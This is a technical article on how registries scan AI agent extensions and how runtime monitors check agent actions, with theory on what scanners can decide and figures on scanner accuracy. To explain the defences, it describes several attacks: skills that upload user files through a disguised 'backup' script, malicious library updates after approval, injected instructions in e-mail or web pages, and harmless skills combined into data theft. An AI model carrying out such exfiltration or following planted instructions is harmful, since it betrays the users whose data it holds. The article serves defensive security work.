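# Install-time scanning and runtime monitoring of AI agent extensions

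## What agent extensions are and when they can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools that let it, for example, run shell commands, edit files, send messages or query a database. An agent extension is third-party material that gives an agent new abilities. The most common kind is a skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools to the agent through MCP, an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. A plugin is a package that can contain both skills and MCP servers. People find extensions in public catalogues called registries, such as the official MCP registry or ClawHub, which is for users of the agent OpenClaw.

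The number of published agent extensions has grown quickly. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 15,082 skills on one marketplace in December 2025, 73,193 on the same marketplace a month later, and 238,180 unique skills across three platforms and GitHub by March 2026. Few users read what they install, so some registries run scanners, programs that read an extension's files and give a verdict on them. The verdict's usefulness depends on what the extension contains when the scanner reads it, how the agent loads it afterwards, and whose permissions it uses.

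### What each kind contains and whose permissions it uses

The Agent Skills specification requires only one file in a skill, SKILL.md, which opens with a short header giving a name and a description, followed by free-form instructions. Authors can add folders of scripts, reference documents and templates. Agents load a skill in stages to save space in the model's context (the text it can take into account at once). Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that at startup the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request. The agent loads the body of SKILL.md when a task seems to match the description, and other files when the task requires them. The model can run a script without ever reading it. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the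 manual for the coding agent Claude Code, labels a helper script in its sample folder "executed, not loaded".

A skill works inside the agent's session, with whatever files, network access and credentials that session has. It has no account or permissions of its own. Pandey and colleagues profiled 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces and found evidence that half could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could reach the network and 13% could access credentials. They inferred these capabilities from the files, and the capabilities don't imply bad intent.

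The header may include a field called allowed-tools. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, this field removes confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available. It therefore does not limit a skill to the listed tools there, although an article from the software company Red Hat recommends it as a limit. The field is also a poor guide to what a skill can do. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header declared anything in it, and Pandey and colleagues judged that 59% of those 770 understated what their files could do.

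Plugins carry slightly more risk because some of their parts run without the model choosing them. Besides skills and MCP servers, a Claude Code plugin can contain hooks, which are commands that the software runs at set moments, such as after every edit. Plugins run with the user's permissions, or as Anthropic's plugin overview puts it, "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". According to *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026), this gives them access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys.

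With an MCP server, the agent's side of the connection, called the client, requests a list of tools. The server returns a tool definition for each one, with a name, a description, an input format and optional hints about behaviour. The model picks a tool from these definitions, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result for the model to read. The server's permissions depend on where it runs. A local server runs on the user's machine and, according to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, has the same privileges as the client unless something confines it. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and has no direct access to the user's disk. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, describes such a server as acting with its own credentials on behalf of many callers. Its definitions and results still enter the model's context, and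 the model may act on them with the user's permissions.

### A skill and a remote server from publication to use

Suppose a harmless skill, meeting-notes, has instructions for turning a transcript into minutes and one script that converts the minutes to PDF. Suppose also that a remote weather server offers a single tool, get_weather, which takes a city's name and returns the conditions there.

When the author of meeting-notes publishes it on ClawHub, a scanner can read every file in its folder. According to OpenClaw's announcement of its scanning partnership with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, the scan runs after publication. ClawHub approves the skill if the verdict is benign, adds a warning but keeps it available if the verdict is suspicious, and blocks downloads if the verdict is malicious. ClawHub also has its own audit system, which OpenClaw says covers each release's instructions,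 metadata, declared permissions and files.

The weather server gives a scanner much less to read. Its publisher submits a record with a name, a version and a web address, and the official registry stores that record but no code. According to the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* page, the registry leaves security scanning to the package registries that host server code and to the marketplaces that reuse its records. A purely remote server has no package, so no package registry scans it. The official registry uses a GitHub account or a domain to verify that the publisher controls the server's name, but it does not verify control of the web address, according to the Model Context Protocol's guide for remote servers.

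Installing meeting-notes means copying the folder. After that, the author can change the copy only through an update, while the user, the agent and any other program with write access to the folder can edit it directly. Installing the weather server means saving its address, perhaps with a login. The server's code is not copied to the user's machine, and the operator keeps full control of that code.

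How extensions are updated varies between products. A hand-copied skill stays the same until somebody replaces it. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* lists automatic updates as a marketplace feature, and Anthropic's security-scanning plugin updates itself unless the user has turned that off. Claude Code checks skills synced from a user's online account about every ten minutes during active work and applies any edits to the running session. Staff at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, review every plugin update by hand before it appears in the marketplace.

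The weather server is updated whenever its operator deploys a change. Its registry record cannot change once published (the Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* page calls version metadata immutable), but the record fixes only the server's address, so the program at that address can still change. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page allows the list of tools to change over time and recommends, but does not require, that servers that support change notices send them. Since the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), these notices go only to clients that have asked for them. They also cover only changes to the list, so if the operator changes what get_weather does without changing its definition, the protocol does not call for a notice.

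The text that reaches the model when an extension loads can differ from the text in the file. Claude Code lets a skill's author embed a command in SKILL.md, then runs the command and replaces it with its output before the model reads the file. (It doesn't do this for synced skills running on a user's own machine.) The client gets the weather server's definitions from the server's reply to its request, or from a recent copy of such a reply. The reply may legitimately depend on the caller's login, so a registry's scanner and a paying customer can receive different lists of definitions.

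When the extensions are in use, the model follows the instructions in meeting-notes and runs the script. If the script depends on an outside library, the computer may download it then, and the library's owner decides what arrives. The client sends "Oslo" to the weather server and gets back a sentence about the weather. Nobody could have reviewed that sentence in advance, because the server has only just produced it.

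### Reading or running, before or after

Static analysis means judging an extension by reading its files without running it, while dynamic analysis means running it. Both can be done before or after installation, although discussions of extension security often pair "static" with checks before installation and "dynamic" with checks after it.

| | Before installation | After installation |
|---|---|---|
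| **Read the extension** | Install-time scan | Repeat scan |
| **Run the extension** | Sandbox test | Runtime monitoring |

An install-time scan of meeting-notes reads its instructions and script. A sandbox test runs the skill in an isolated environment, usually on made-up data, and records its effects. Pandey and colleagues did both, having a language model read each bundle in full and then logging processes, tool calls and network activity in an instrumented sandbox. A repeat scan reads the files again on a schedule or after an update. Runtime monitoring observes the agent's actions during real work and, where possible, blocks some of them. Its simplest form is a confirmation prompt before a sensitive tool call. The Model Context Protocol recommends such prompts, along with a log of tool use.

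A repeat scan can catch a file that has changed since approval, but anything that was hard to recognise in the first scan is likely to be just as hard to recognise in the second. A sandbox test can expose behaviour that is not obvious from the text, but only for the tasks and version tested. Runtime monitoring covers the actual session and its data, but the extension is already running by then, and a monitor that only records will report some harm after it has happened.

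Of the extensions in the table, the remote server is the hardest to check by reading. A scanner can read its tool definitions, and a repeat scan can compare today's definitions with the ones a reviewer approved, but neither scan can examine the server's code. Pinning has the same limit. It means accepting only the exact version or content that was reviewed, usually by comparing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. A client can pin every file in meeting-notes, but for the weather server it can pin only the definition of get_weather, not the code behind it.

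### Four reasons an install-time scan can miss harm

An extension may contain nothing harmful when it is scanned and become harmful later. For example, meeting-notes loads the newest release of a library, and a month after the scan the library's owner publishes a malicious one. *Agent Skills Threat Model*, published by SafeDep, a company that sells software supply-chain security, describes this case. Any change in an extension's content or behaviour after its review is called a post-approval change, and a malicious one is called a rug pull. A better scanner would not find the malicious release, because it does not exist at the time of the scan. A scanner can at most flag the dependency as a risk because its version is not fixed, but many honest authors leave versions unfixed too.

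Sometimes a scanner misses malicious content that is present but hard to recognise, and this is the only cause of misses that better scanners can directly reduce. A line in meeting-notes that sends each set of minutes to an outside address could be a backup feature or a theft, and the wording may not show which. Much of a skill is ordinary prose, so a scanner has to judge meaning and purpose as well as match known malicious code. Careful human reviewers find this difficult too. When Pandey and colleagues had reviewers read whole bundles, the lead reviewer rejected two plausible accusations on a second look. In one, the supposed device fingerprint was a random identifier that the skill generated locally.

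In other cases the effect depends on the model, the environment or the other extensions present. A tool that searches e-mail is fairly safe alone but much less safe alongside a tool that can post to the web. In a March 2026 blog post on tool annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) use the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" to describe this risk: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three is open to data theft, because language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or e-mail. Each part can come from a different extension, and a scan of any one of them may correctly find nothing malicious. The maintainers conclude that risk depends on the session as a whole. Pandey and colleagues also cite a study by Nöther and colleagues in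 which most of 473 popular skills had some configuration that led to a malicious action. Nöther and colleagues were searching for such configurations, so the result does not mean that most popular skills are dangerous as installed.

Finally, an action can be harmless in general but forbidden by the operator, the person or organisation running the agent. A skill that sends recordings to an outside transcription service is convenient for a student but may breach confidentiality at a law firm. Even the meaning of "external" depends on the setting. The Model Context Protocol maintainers note that it can mean anything beyond the corporate network or anything beyond the local machine. A public registry cannot know every customer's rules, but an organisation that scans extensions for itself can include its own, so this is mostly a weakness of scanning on behalf of strangers.

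### Measuring a check's errors

Three rates describe how often a check gets its verdicts right. Suppose that a scanner examines 100 extensions, of which 10 are bad.

| | Scanner flags | Scanner passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Harmless** | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| **Total** | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of bad extensions that the scanner flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless extensions that it passes, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged extensions that are bad, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. So this scanner catches most of the bad extensions, but slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

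Precision depends heavily on how common bad extensions are. If only 10 extensions in 1,000 are bad, the same scanner flags 8 of those and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, and its precision drops to about 7%. Bad extensions may be even rarer in real registries. In a study that Pandey and colleagues summarise, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills, picked out 4,287 suspicious ones by static analysis, ran those, and confirmed 157 as malicious. That is about 16 in 10,000, probably an undercount, since they ran only the skills that already looked suspicious. At that rate, the scanner in the table would have a precision of roughly 1%. Precision measured on a test set that is half malware is therefore a poor guide to how the same tool would perform on a live registry.

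All three rates also depend on what counts as bad. In the sample that Pandey and colleagues studied, about one listing in twenty received a verdict of suspicious or malicious, a quarter had what they judged serious exposure, and seven in ten had at least one elevated capability, such as shell access. A tool that scans for malice and one that scans for dangerous capability will therefore disagree about many skills, even if both work correctly. Runtime monitors usually judge single actions, so their rates apply to actions rather than whole extensions. If an agent makes 500 harmless tool calls a day, a monitor with 99% specificity will raise about five false alarms daily.

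## What theory says scanners and monitors can decide

An install-time scanner has to predict what an extension will do from its files. Computer scientists proved decades ago that no program can do this correctly for every program, although the result leaves more room for useful scanning than it first appears to. A simpler limit, and a more important one in practice, is that an extension's behaviour depends partly on things that are not in its files. Runtime monitors can observe these when they arrive, but only for one run at a time and only up to the present moment.

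### Why no scanner can be right about every program

The shortest proof concerns viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that there was a perfect detector, which could read any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus. Cohen then described a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict. If the detector answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects other programs, so it is one. Either answer is wrong, so no perfect detector can exist. The same argument, with uploading the user's files in place of infection, rules out a perfect detector of data theft.

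Alan Turing had used similar self-reference in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop. This is known as the halting problem. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result to nearly every question about behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others lack it. No procedure can decide such a property correctly for every program. For a scanner that looks for data theft, the standard proof goes as follows:

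1. Assume that the scanner always decides correctly whether a program ever uploads a private file.
2. Choose any program A and any input for it.
3. Write a new program, T, which first runs A on that input in isolation, so that nothing A does can count as an upload, and then uploads a private file.
4. If A stops, T goes on to upload the file. If A runs forever, T never gets that far.
5. The scanner's verdict on T therefore reveals whether A stops. No program can reveal this for every A, so the scanner in step 1 cannot exist.

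The theorem does not apply to questions about text. A scanner can always tell whether SKILL.md contains a web address or whether a script contains a given command. But even some narrow questions about behaviour are undecidable, meaning no procedure answers them correctly in every case. One example, included in Selcuk, Orhan and Batur's review of such results for malware analysis, is detecting behaviour that appears only under some trigger.

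Both proofs are about programs in general-purpose languages, so they apply directly to the scripts in a skill and to the code of an MCP server. They don't strictly apply to a skill's prose, which has no fixed meaning apart from the model that reads it. But a scanner still can't always be right about skill folders that contain scripts, because it can't always be right about the scripts.

Every question about a real computer is decidable in principle because its memory is finite, but finding the answer can take too long to be practical. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that a checker that is always right may need about 2^m steps for a machine with m bits of memory, which is the number of states the machine can be in. Questions with a time limit are easier, since running a program in a sandbox for an hour shows whether it misbehaves within that hour.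 But Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that only reads the program, and is always right, cannot be much faster than the sandbox in the worst case. A scan that is quick on every program must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not imply that scanners are often wrong. Cohen's program defeats only the detector it calls, so its author must know which detector that is. To test how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions each in a very simple language. About 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest unsafe programs, an 8-step test run missed 30.2% and a 32-step run missed 0.2%. A 128-step run missed no unsafe programs of any length. Pérez-Acle describes the obstacle as "adversarial rather than typical".

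I would be wary of applying these rates to extensions, which nobody writes at random.

Some people who write agent extensions are the adversaries that the theorems describe, so the result is more reassuring about careless authors than about malicious ones. Cohen had already noted that each virus can be caught by some detection scheme, but that no scheme can catch every virus. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

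A scanner can also avoid one kind of error completely by accepting more of the other. The Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF programs, which are small programs that extend the kernel, admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle gives the general condition for such a gatekeeper. It needs a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and it may admit or refuse anything that falls in neither group.

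How many safe programs a cautious scanner rejects depends on how crude its admission rule is. Pérez-Acle applied the rule "admit only machines that contain no forbidden operation anywhere" to every possible machine of a simple type with three, four and five states. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five.

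*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies the cautious approach to skills. Its analyser, SkillFortify, overestimates what a skill might do and compares the estimate with the capabilities the skill declares. The paper includes a proof that if the analyser reports no violation, the skill cannot exceed its declaration. The analyser will flag some harmless skills, and the guarantee covers only behaviour that the analyser's model represents. Web addresses and shell commands that a skill builds while running may require dynamic analysis. A skill can also do harm without exceeding its declaration if it declares broad access and misuses it.

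### The argument from missing input

Rice and Cohen let the scanner see the whole program and show that it still cannot always work out the answer. With agent extensions the scanner often lacks part of the information, and then no amount of computing power will help. The argument has three premises:

1. What an extension does in use depends on its files, the model that reads them, content that arrives from elsewhere, and the environment, which includes the user's data, the date and the other extensions present.
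2. An install-time scanner's verdict depends only on the files.
3. For some sets of files, the extension causes harm under one combination of the other factors and no harm under another.

The second premise implies that the scanner gives the same verdict in both cases described in the third. Since one case is harmful and the other is not, the verdict is wrong in one of them. For example, the next release of the unpinned library in meeting-notes could be a bug fix or malware, and the scanner reads the same bytes either way.

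Randomizing the verdict does not remove this limit. If a scanner flags these files with probability p, it raises a false alarm with probability p in the harmless future and misses the attack with probability 1 − p in the harmful one. The two error rates add up to 1 for any p, which is no better than tossing a coin without reading the files. The same limit applies to a careful human reviewer or a scanner built on a very capable model.

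In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider distinguish two ways an enforcement mechanism can fail. It may lack the computational power to use the information it has, in which case a different mechanism might succeed. Or it may be unable to observe something the policy depends on, in which case every mechanism limited to the same information fails. Their model of a program includes an input tape for information that becomes available only as the program runs, such as what a user types.

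People who build and test skill scanners largely accept the premises. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) acknowledges that the pre-install analyser it presents may miss the execution context and resources that a skill resolves at run time. *AgentTrap* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, concludes that static analysis cannot establish how safely a particular combination of model, agent software and environment will handle such a skill. An organisation that scans for itself can weaken the second premise by telling the scanner which model and settings it uses, but it cannot supply content that does not yet exist.

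The third premise needs only one set of files to be true. The argument therefore rules out a perfect scanner, but only measurement can show how many extensions are affected. A scanner can still answer a different question, such as whether a skill could load code that nobody has reviewed. The correct answer to that question is the same in both futures of meeting-notes, and a cautious scanner can answer yes, though it will also flag skills from many honest authors.

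### Forbidding remote content and unpinned updates

A registry could try to make the third premise false by forbidding remote content and unpinned updates. The author of meeting-notes would have to put the library in the folder or pin it, and the client would refuse any file that had changed. This would stop changes to files and libraries after approval, so the code that runs would be the code that the scanner read, and a malicious new release would never reach the user.

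The scan still lacks some of the input, because the model can change and every transcript is new text, much of it from people other than the user. The ban also needs enforcing. Whether a script will ever fetch something from the network is a question about its behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no scan can decide it for every script. The registry can reject every script that has any means of reaching the network, which excludes many harmless ones, or the client can cut off network access while the skill runs. The second option is a runtime control, so what the scan gains from the ban depends partly on enforcement after installation.

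The ban also prevents some legitimate uses. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) considers recording a hash at scan time and checking it again before each run, and notes that this breaks skills that update themselves. Security fixes have to wait for a new review. A remote weather server cannot comply at all, because its purpose is to provide remote content. Cohen described the same trade-off in *Computer Viruses* (1987). Isolation was the only provably safe policy against viruses, but it was unacceptable "if we wish to benefit from the work of others". Cohen added that cautious, imprecise restrictions tend to push a system towards isolation, because each information flow they wrongly block makes sharing less useful.

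The gap between approval and use also causes an older kind of bug, called time of check to time of use. In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. If another process replaces the file between the two steps, the program opens something it never checked. The usual fix is to tie the check to the use, for example by opening the file first and then checking the opened file. Pinning is the equivalent fix for extensions, where the gap can last months instead of milliseconds.

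That repair works only if the client can hold on to the object that was checked, and it can't do this with the weather server's code or answers. The comparison also covers only part of the missing-input argument, since two people who install the same skill at the same moment may see different behaviour because they use different models, even if nothing has changed since the check.

### What a monitor can enforce

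A runtime monitor can wait for the weather server's next answer and check what the agent does with it, so it does not have to predict the answer. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has access only to the current run, so whether a run breaks the policy must depend on that run alone. The monitor has no information about future steps, so it cannot let an unacceptable run continue on the chance that later steps will put it right. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, because otherwise it would never halt the run.

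Schneider showed that a policy which meets these conditions is a safety property, in the technical sense of a rule that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, every run s that violates the rule has a finite beginning, s[..i] (its first i steps), after which no further steps t can make the run comply.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A version for agents forbids any network send after the agent has read a secret. The monitor needs to remember only one fact:

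| What has happened so far | Agent reads a secret | Agent sends data | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No secret read** | Allow, and move to "secret read" | Allow | Allow |
| **Secret read** | Allow | Halt | Allow |

This is a safety property because the forbidden send happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone. "Every participant eventually receives the minutes" is not a safety property, because the minutes may still arrive however long the participants have waited, so no finite record proves a violation. Adding a deadline would make it a safety property, but a monitor could not enforce it by halting the agent, because the deadline would still pass. So although these monitors can enforce only safety properties, they cannot enforce all of them.

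The word "sends" in the table is hard to define in practice. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule does what its author intended only if the definition covers them all. An agent can send data in an e-mail, in the parameters of a tool call or through a script's own network connection.

Recognising a send is also easier than judging whether it is legitimate. Cohen argued that detecting viruses by their behaviour is undecidable, as is detecting them by their text. He gave the example of a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which does what a virus does but for a legitimate purpose. Cohen's argument is compatible with Schneider's result, since a monitor can halt every action of a given type without being able to decide which of them are legitimate.

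Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this line of work to gates that allow or block an agent's tool calls before they take effect. Two of Ray's example policies are a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. A gate can enforce both exactly, with a few counters and a record of the revocation. A third policy forbids e-mailing personal information to unapproved recipients, but only a fallible classifier can judge whether a text contains personal information.

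With a judge that can make mistakes, the gate has to trade missed violations against wrongly blocked actions. Ray shows that for any given information there is a best possible trade-off, which no combination of classifiers using that information can beat. Blocking an action also changes what the agent tries next, so error rates measured without the gate may not hold once it is in place.

### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

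Hamlen and colleagues compare static analysis and monitoring with a third method, program rewriting, which changes a program before it runs so that it cannot break the policy.

| Method | What it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Static analysis** | Policies that a procedure can decide in finite time for every program | The program stops within 100 steps |
| **Monitoring** | Safety properties whose violation the monitor can recognise and prevent in time | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector |
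| **Rewriting** | Most of the above, and some policies that neither of the others can enforce | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

A monitor can enforce any policy that static analysis can, because it can run the same analysis when the program loads. Static analysis can't enforce every policy that a monitor can. For example, deciding in advance whether a program will ever write to the boot sector is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can simply stop the program when it is about to do so.

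Monitoring is still not always the better choice. Hamlen and colleagues point out that monitors usually slow a program down and may discover a violation late in a run, when somebody has to undo half-finished work. Static analysis finds the problem before the program runs. Their comparison also assumes that both methods have the same information, including the program's text. A monitor that sees an agent's tool calls but not the extension's files lacks some of the information a scanner has, so the theorem does not show that such a monitor can replace a scanner.

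A sandbox test counts as static analysis in this scheme, because it runs the program for a limited time and gives a verdict before real use. So it has the same theoretical limit as reading the files, although it may reveal more. A test of meeting-notes would load whichever library release was current on the day of the test.

Hamlen and colleagues also corrected Schneider's account by identifying safety properties whose violations a monitor can detect only when it is too late to prevent them. In their example, a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. The program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to a second program, and then the first program uses it again. A monitor can detect this reuse but cannot stop the two programs from using the resource at once. An agent's monitor is in a similar position if it identifies a message as confidential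 only after the agent has sent it.

Rewriting is more powerful because it works without first determining what kind of program is being rewritten. In the secret-file example, the rewriter changes the program so that any listing of the folder omits the file. This prevents a program from reacting to the file without changing the behavior of one that would have ignored it. A client can get much the same effect without changing the meeting-notes script by running it in a folder that contains only the transcript.

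### Why one run may not reveal a leak

Information-flow policies forbid a program's visible behaviour from depending on a secret. Like the secret-file policy, they compare what a program does with what it would have done otherwise. An agent might read a confidential file about whether a merger will go ahead, then book a public meeting room for Tuesday. The booking reveals the secret if the agent would have booked Thursday had the merger been off, but reveals nothing if it would have booked Tuesday whatever the file said. A monitor watching the Tuesday run records the same steps in both cases.

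Schneider argues formally that information flow is not a property of single runs. If a rule judges each run by itself, a program that complies with it will still comply after some of its possible runs are removed. But removing runs can create an information leak. An agent that might book either day, whatever the file says, leaks nothing. If we remove the runs in which it books Thursday although the merger is on, and those in which it books Tuesday although the merger is off, the day of the booking reveals whether the merger is on. Computer scientists call conditions on whole sets of runs hyperproperties. A monitor that only watches and halts runs cannot enforce the condition on information flow exactly.

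A runtime monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one its operator wants. For example, banning every send after the agent reads a secret prevents leaks through those sends, but it also stops the agent from booking a room for reasons unrelated to the secret.

Running the program twice with different secrets and comparing the results helps only partly. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, this test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length, and longer tests did not reduce the error. In the cases examined, both runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so they never matched when compared. Comparing two runs of an agent is even harder, because a language model's randomness can make them differ even when the secret has no influence.

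### What a monitor has to be able to rely on

All these results assume a monitor that works as intended. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) set out three requirements for a reference monitor, the component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. The system must invoke the monitor on every attempt, no unauthorised party may be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. Schneider's theorem assumes the first two requirements, since the monitor's input must be complete and the program must not be able to interfere with it. Schneider also requires the monitor to have enough control over the program to stop it.

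For agents, whether a monitor meets the first requirement depends on where it runs. A monitor that checks tool calls can observe the command that starts a script, but not the network connections the script opens. A monitor in the operating system can observe those connections, but may not have access to the task the user gave the agent. Neither can observe what the operator of a remote server does with data after it arrives.

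The second requirement counts against having the agent's own model monitor itself, because the model reads the extension's instructions when it decides. A separate program with its own permissions is better isolated, but a language model used as a judge still has to read text an attacker may have written.

Such a judge also fits the third requirement poorly, because nobody can yet inspect a large model and establish that it will always judge correctly. A short list of permitted destinations is easy to verify, but checking a message's destination against it does not reveal whether the message contains confidential information.

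## How accurate install-time scanners are

A perfect scanner is impossible in theory. In 2026, several teams measured how often real scanners are wrong, mostly on skills. The most sensitive scanners caught more than nine in ten malicious skills in their tests, and the least sensitive caught about one in five. Many of the sensitive scanners also flagged a large share of harmless skills. The figures depend on the scanner's design and on how the researchers decided which skills were malicious.

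### Four ways to scan one skill

Suppose somebody publishes a malicious copy of meeting-notes. Its SKILL.md tells the agent to write the minutes, convert them to PDF and then run a backup script. The script sends the PDF to the publisher's server, which the skill's description does not mention.

A scanner based on pattern rules searches the files for text that often appears in malicious or careless code, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. It would find the upload command in the backup script, but it would also find that command in an honest one. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the false alarms of a pattern-based scanner from Cisco. One rule meant to catch injected code matched any function called "compile", including the one that Python programmers use to prepare a text search. Other rules matched made-up passwords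 in test files.

VirusTotal submits a skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services, which look mainly for known malware and known bad addresses, so it would probably not flag a newly written backup script that contacts a new server.

Data-flow tracing follows values through a program. When the backup script opens the PDF, the scanner labels the contents as possibly private and carries that label through every assignment and function call. If labelled data reaches a network request, the scanner reports it. This distinguishes a script that uploads the user's minutes from one that sends only a version number. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that marks an upload of possibly private data as unresolved, because the code does not show whether the user approved the recipient.

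A language model used as a judge can read a skill's instructions and script together and compare them with its stated purpose. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* describes this as an optional step in the company's SkillSpector scanner, after fast checks for 68 patterns in 17 categories. A judge could flag a skill for writing meeting minutes because it has no stated reason to send them to a stranger's server, or it could accept "backup" as the reason. Sensitivity also depends on the model, ranging from 61.5% to 94.0% when *From Instructions to Exploits* ran Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scanner with five models on the same skills.

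ClawHub puts a further judge on top of several scanners. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe the process:

1. Static pattern analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector each examine the skill.
2. A language model called ClawScan reads their results, along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation context.
3. ClawScan gives one verdict (clean, suspicious or malicious), and the registry writes a skill card that documents the skill.

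Koc and colleagues place these steps before a skill appears in the catalogue, whereas OpenClaw's earlier announcement described a scan after publication. They also propose a final cryptographic signature, which ClawHub had not yet introduced. For the malicious meeting-notes skill, the pattern rules might flag an upload, VirusTotal might report nothing and SkillSpector might flag undisclosed data transfer. ClawScan would then have to weigh these results.

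### Joining instructions, code and other skills

The backup script has a real counterpart. *From Instructions to Exploits* describes a presentation skill that required the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit, and the script sent the presentation to an outside server. The instruction looks like routine housekeeping, and the script on its own is an ordinary upload tool. The theft is visible only when a scanner connects the two. The paper's scanner, SCS, does this as follows:

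1. It splits SKILL.md into single steps, using headings and list items as boundaries.
2. A language model translates each step that does something into short program-like statements, using a fixed list of operations. "Run the backup script on the PDF" becomes something like run_script("backup.py", v1), where v1 is the PDF from an earlier step.
3. Ordinary software checks the statements and returns any that use an unknown operation or an undefined variable to the model for correction.
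4. SCS parses the skill's scripts and joins them with the translated instructions in one graph, which records where each piece of data goes.
5. Fixed rules search the graph for dangerous combinations.

The rules use three labels on each value: how trustworthy its source is, how sensitive its content is, and which operations produced it. When two values are combined, the result gets the lower trust level, the higher sensitivity level and the operations of both. A typical rule reports possible data theft if an operation with network access sends out data that includes a value labeled "sensitive" or higher.

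With this design, the model mostly translates and fixed rules make most of the security decisions, though a model still decides whether a passage is really trying to override the agent's safety rules. The translation is fairly reliable. The five models got between 92.5% and 94.5% of 400 human-annotated steps from real skills entirely right. SCS can still miss behaviour outside its list of operations, and sensitive data in files whose names don't indicate what they contain.

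Gandhi and colleagues also look for the between-skill risks described earlier. In their example, a backup skill copies access keys into a shared folder, and another author's debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. Their scanner examines a new skill alongside those already installed. It links two skills if one writes a file or setting that the other reads, or if one calls the other by name. It then looks for paths from a skill that handles sensitive data to a skill that sends data out. A language model can propose links that appear only in the skills' prose, and a verifying model must quote evidence for every link before the scanner reports a path.

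Gandhi and colleagues tested a graph-based scanner on 1,325 sets of skills adapted from SCR-Bench, a benchmark of skills that are harmless alone but risky together. The scanner found 665 of the 668 risky sets and wrongly flagged 9 of the 657 others. A language model that reviewed the same sets without a graph found 657 of the risky sets but wrongly flagged 362 of the others. The benchmark's creators designed the risky sets to interact, and the scanner's rules cover much the same kinds of interaction, so the scanner may be less accurate on skills that users happen to combine. In 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, it identified two risky combinations, one of which paired a skill that retrieves past conversations with a skill that posts to Slack.

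A public registry can't easily offer this check, since it would need to know which other skills each user has installed.

### How far ClawHub's scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills, as of 31 May 2026. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of them, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static rules 6.6%. For any pair of scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and 468 by all three.

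The 10.4% overlap between the static rules and SkillSpector makes their disagreement look larger than it is, because the static rules flagged only 4,434 skills while SkillSpector flagged 32,856. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the static rules did, the overlap would have been only 13.5% of the skills flagged by at least one of them. SkillSpector flagged 3,511 of the 4,434, or 79%, although it would have flagged nearly half of them by chance. VirusTotal and the static rules are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They had only 586 in common, about 6% of the skills flagged by at least one of them.

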